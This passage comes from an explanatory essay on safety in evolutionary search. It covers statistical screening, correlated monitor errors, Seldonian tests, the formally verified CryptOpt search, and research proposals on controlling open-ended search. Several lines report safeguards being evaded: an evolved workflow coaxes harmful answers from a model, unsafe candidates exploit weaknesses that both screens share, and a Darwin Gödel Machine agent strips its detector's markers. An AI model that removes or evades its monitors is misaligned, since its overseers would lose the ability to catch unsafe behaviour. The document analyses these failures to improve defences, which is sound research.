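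An evolving part can also get around a safeguard that works as intended. The language model in Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment never changed, but the evolved workflow asked it for three answers to each harmful request and tended to favour a detailed one. Testing the assembled system would catch such problems more often, but each evaluation would take more computation, which loses part of the advantage of evolving a single component.

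### Screening a million candidates

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, 1 per cent of them are unsafe, and a screen catches 99.9 per cent of the unsafe ones. About ten of the 10,000 unsafe candidates get through. If the screen passes every safe candidate, a randomly chosen survivor has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being unsafe.

An evolutionary search picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the scores of safe candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The scores of unsafe candidates have the same spread but a higher average, because those candidates have fewer restrictions. The table gives the chance that the best-scoring survivor is one of the ten unsafe candidates.

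| Average advantage of unsafe candidates | Chance that the best survivor is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| 20 points | 3% |
| 30 points | 29% |
| 40 points | 87% |
| 50 points | 99.9% |

The screen is equally accurate in every row, but the rows differ in how much a candidate gains by being unsafe. A builder who knows only the screen's accuracy therefore cannot tell how safe the winner is.

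A second screen that also catches 99.9 per cent of unsafe candidates would greatly reduce the number that get through if the two screens' errors were independent, meaning that passing one screen does not make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass the other. On average, 0.01 unsafe candidates per search would then pass both, so about one search in a hundred would let any through.

Two screens often make the same mistakes, for example when the same people wrote both sets of tests or the same language model does both inspections. Suppose each unsafe candidate that passes the first screen has a one in ten chance of relying on a weakness that both screens share. On average, one unsafe candidate then passes both screens, a hundred times as many as with independent errors, and the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. Making the second screen ten times as accurate on all the other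 candidates would hardly change these figures. The builder would do better to use a different kind of screen, such as a physical speed limiter alongside an inspection of the code.

Yudkowsky proposed two layers of screening for an evolutionary tournament run by an AI that already had good goals. The first layer would use a tenth of the available computing capacity and should be strong enough to catch every harmful mutation by itself. The second would use all of the capacity. If a harmful mutation got past the first layer, the organisers should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament format. He expected about a thousand harmful mutations to get past only the first layer before one got past both.

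The early warning is a good idea, and it adds little work compared with running the tournament. But his estimate assumes that harmful mutations range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, so a few moderately hard ones will trigger the warning before a very hard one appears. A mutation that exploits a weakness shared by both layers won't trigger the warning, and selection will favour it if it also raises the score.

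### Tests with a stated confidence

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues described *Seldonian* algorithms, which let the user define undesirable behaviour and limit the chance that the algorithm will return a solution that shows it. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. If the test cannot establish safety with the required confidence, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on predicting students' grades without gender bias and on adjusting insulin doses for people with diabetes. The guarantee comes from the final test, so it holds whether evolution or some other method produced the candidate.

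The simplest version of such a test counts failures. If a candidate fails in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A system that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. A builder who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

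Testing more candidates gives unsafe ones more chances to pass by luck, so each candidate has to pass more tests. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, each of 1,000 candidates would have to pass about 9,900 tests, and each of a million about 16,800. The number per candidate rises slowly, but a million candidates could need up to 17 billion tests in total. Choosing one finalist first and testing only that one takes far fewer tests.

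Rare disasters are a worse problem for this method, because showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion situations takes about three billion tests without a failure. The result also holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the test data, so the confidence level no longer applies if the robot moves to a warehouse with ramps.

### CryptOpt: a search that nobody has to trust

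A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combined such proofs with evolutionary search to write code for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web connections and Bitcoin payments. This code does arithmetic on very large numbers. It has to be fast because computers run it often, and a mistake can create a security hole. Experts therefore often write it by hand in assembly language, the processor's own instructions.

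A tool called Fiat Cryptography could already generate such arithmetic with a computer-checked proof of correctness, and all the major web browsers use code from it. But the proof only covered the code down to a simple intermediate language. An ordinary compiler then produced the final instructions, which were slower than the experts' code and might contain errors the compiler had introduced.

CryptOpt replaces the compiler with a search:

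1. It translates the intermediate program into assembly, making arbitrary choices wherever several would be correct.
2. It mutates the result. One kind of mutation moves an operation to another position, after its inputs are ready and before anything uses its result. The other replaces an instruction with a different one that does the same job.
3. It runs the old and new versions many times on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower.
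4. After 200,000 mutations, it passes the fastest program to a separate checker.

The search starts from 20 random versions and gives each 1,000 mutations. The best of them gets the remaining 180,000.

The checker works through the original program and the evolved one using symbols instead of numbers. After an addition, for example, it records that a register holds *x* + *y*. It puts every expression into a standard form, partly by sorting the terms of sums, so that *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* become identical. If the final output expressions of both programs match, the programs give the same results for every input.

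Kuepper and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that this checker accepts only equivalent programs, though it may reject some correct ones. The guarantee holds if Coq works and the formal description of the processor is accurate. A bug in the mutation code can therefore reduce speed or waste a run, but it cannot get a wrong program accepted. The builders can rely on the evolved program's answers without understanding the search or even the program itself.

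The check took between a fraction of a second and about five minutes, depending on the function, while producing and checking all 18 functions took 20 to 40 hours on each machine. Averaged over ten types of processor, the evolved code ran 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. In complete cryptographic routines it was about as fast as the experts' code, and on three recent Intel processors it was faster than any of the other versions tested.

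Restricting the mutations also made the search more effective. The researchers compared CryptOpt with STOKE, a program that makes random changes to assembly code without requiring them to preserve the code's behaviour. STOKE mostly ran out of time or produced code that was wrong or would not assemble. The only function it improved was still 73 per cent slower than CryptOpt's version. Almost every random change to a long calculation breaks it, so a search that excludes the changes that break it has far fewer useless candidates to test.

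The proof covers what the program computes and which memory it changes, but not how long it takes. An attacker who can measure the running time may be able to work out a secret key. To prevent this, Kuepper and colleagues rely on a representation in which intermediate programs contain no branches or memory addresses that depend on secret data, and no permitted mutation can introduce any. The checker offers some backup by rejecting any program that contains a jump.

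They also used the search to improve C code from Bitcoin's library, and the result ran about 4 per cent faster than the library's hand-written assembly. They could not check this version, because they had no matching program in Fiat Cryptography's language to compare it with.

### What a proof can specify

CryptOpt had an ideal specification, a slower program already known to be correct. Other useful specifications describe a single property instead of everything a program should do. For example, part of CryptOpt's theorem guarantees that the evolved code changes no memory except its outputs and its own working space.

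Proofs used to take so much expert labour that they were impractical for most builders. Anthropic mentions that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. That labour is now largely automated, so an evolutionary search could require a proof from every finalist, though deciding what to prove has become the harder part. Lehre's agent already has to prove a speed bound for each algorithm it submits.

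The properties that people can specify well concern the program itself, because they can be defined exactly in terms of instructions and numbers. For example, a proof can establish that a program stays within its own memory, gives the same output as a reference program, never commands a speed above 2 metres per second, or never sends data marked as private.

"Harmless" does not yet have a formal definition that a proof could use. Whether an action harms someone depends on people and events outside the program, and a proof can refer to these only through a formal model of the world. A robot's builders could prove that it stops whenever its vision module reports a person, but proving that it stops whenever a person is present would require a definition of "person" in terms of pixels, which nobody has. Proving that advice is harmless is harder still, because the same instructions for opening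 a lock may help a locked-out tenant or a burglar.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that the field has no procedure for writing a fitness function that includes all the moral intuitions, common sense and cultural norms that may bear on a task. A proof of safety needs the same knowledge, stated even more exactly.

A search can exploit an incomplete specification as easily as an incomplete test. GenProg's repaired sorting program always returned an empty list, so a proof that its output is always in order would have been valid. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Any programmer would notice if that condition were missing, but the list of missing conditions may be very long when the specification covers the behaviour of a general AI.

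### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky did describe a form of directed evolution that "would probably work out okay". Its builders would have to meet these conditions:

- The first AI in the tournament already has a sound goal system, which treats its programmers' instructions as evidence of what they meant and can therefore correct their mistakes.
- Evolution works on components, and the goal system is protected.
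- The training scenarios distinguish AIs with good goals from the rest.
- The builders aim for good goals directly, without trying to reproduce human instincts such as returning favours.
- Survival and reproduction depend entirely on performing tasks, and the AIs never have to fight or compete for resources to stay alive.
- The builders screen each mutated design as early as possible.
- They accept full responsibility for the safety of the result.

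It matters that the search starts from an AI with good goals, because mutations can then only damage those goals, and tests might detect the damage. He thought that if the first AI understood in detail how to treat people, and the tests covered a decent range of situations, any simple mutation of that understanding might well fail at least one test. The AIs would also help screen their successors, since they would want them to have good goals too. He suggested keeping copies of the original AI to look for gradual changes that later generations might miss in themselves.

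Even so, he concluded that directed evolution would be "substantially less safe than self-modification". An AI that modifies itself can predict that a change will damage a safeguard and reject the change, as long as its model of itself includes the safeguard. In a tournament, the safeguard survives only if some test selects for it.

The comparison depends on the first condition, which no developer can yet claim to meet. Foresight protects a safeguard only if the system making the changes is trying to preserve it. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its detector's markers while modifying itself. That system combines self-modification with selection, so it is not a clean test of either, but it shows that informed changes can remove a safeguard faster than random ones would. His practical conditions are more convincing, because protecting critical parts, testing for safety during the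 search and screening early are sensible in any evolutionary system, whether or not its first member has good goals.

### Safety as a research problem

Lehman, then at Uber AI, was more hopeful. He looked in evolutionary computation for five safety problems that other researchers had identified in machine learning: harmful side effects, reward hacking, limited human supervision, dangerous experiments during learning, and situations that differ from training. He argued that the field had mostly avoided these problems by keeping its experiments simple. For example, a simulated robot in a maze that contains only walls cannot break anything valuable. He proposed harder benchmarks, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects, so that researchers could measure which methods cause the fewest accidents.

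Methods that check only the final product can't prevent damage during the search, when an unsafe candidate run in the real world can cause harm in its first evaluation. A robot controller may be safe while a mutated copy of it is not, and in some robotics tasks most mutations badly degrade behaviour. To make experiments during learning safer, Lehman suggested mutation operators that make smaller changes to behaviour, and a model that learns from human decisions to block dangerous actions. He doubted that anyone could solve the problem without some human supervision, since a system has to learn what is dangerous from somewhere.

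He also saw a use for evolution in testing. Some evolutionary methods look for many different good solutions instead of one, and researchers have used them to find varied images that an image classifier confidently mislabels. The same methods could search for situations in which a robot fails. This would improve a screen most for failures that are rare but possible to find, which random tests are worst at catching.

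Safety constraints are harder to impose when the search has no fixed goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) considers *open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new and interesting things, as natural evolution does. The designer sets up an environment and incentives and waits to see what develops. The paper compares this to regulating an economy. Historical evidence is mixed on how well people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

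They suggested experiments to measure how much control is possible. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far apart they end up. Another, which they call *selective discovery*, requires a search to find good designs of certain kinds without ever evaluating a successful design of a forbidden kind. In a simple version, the search has to find as many new ways for a robot to move as it can without testing any that hit a wall. They offered few confident recommendations and said it was unclear whether the conflict between creativity and control could be resolved.

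*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) proposes several specific controls. Monitors that are cheap to run would check everything the search produces and pass doubtful cases to more expensive monitors, and ultimately to people. The search would take only limited steps away from behaviour already known to be safe, and a "complexity budget" would keep its products simple enough for people to evaluate. Some rules would stay fixed throughout. Safety tests would continue for as long as the system kept changing, because passing a test is weak evidence that later versions are safe.

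The paper proposes these methods but does not test them, and several would run into the problems described above. Layers of monitors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A limit on novelty needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, which is hard to find because a small change in code can make a large change in behaviour.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that an open-ended system cannot be safe, fast and novel at the same time, so its builders have to give up some of one to get the other two. They do not prove this, and the severity of the trade-off depends largely on how much work checking takes. The trade-off was small for CryptOpt, which needed only a few minutes of checking after hours of search, but CryptOpt had a fixed goal and an exact specification. A system that invents new kinds of products needs a new specification for each kind, and people may take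 much longer to write one than the search takes to produce the next kind of product.
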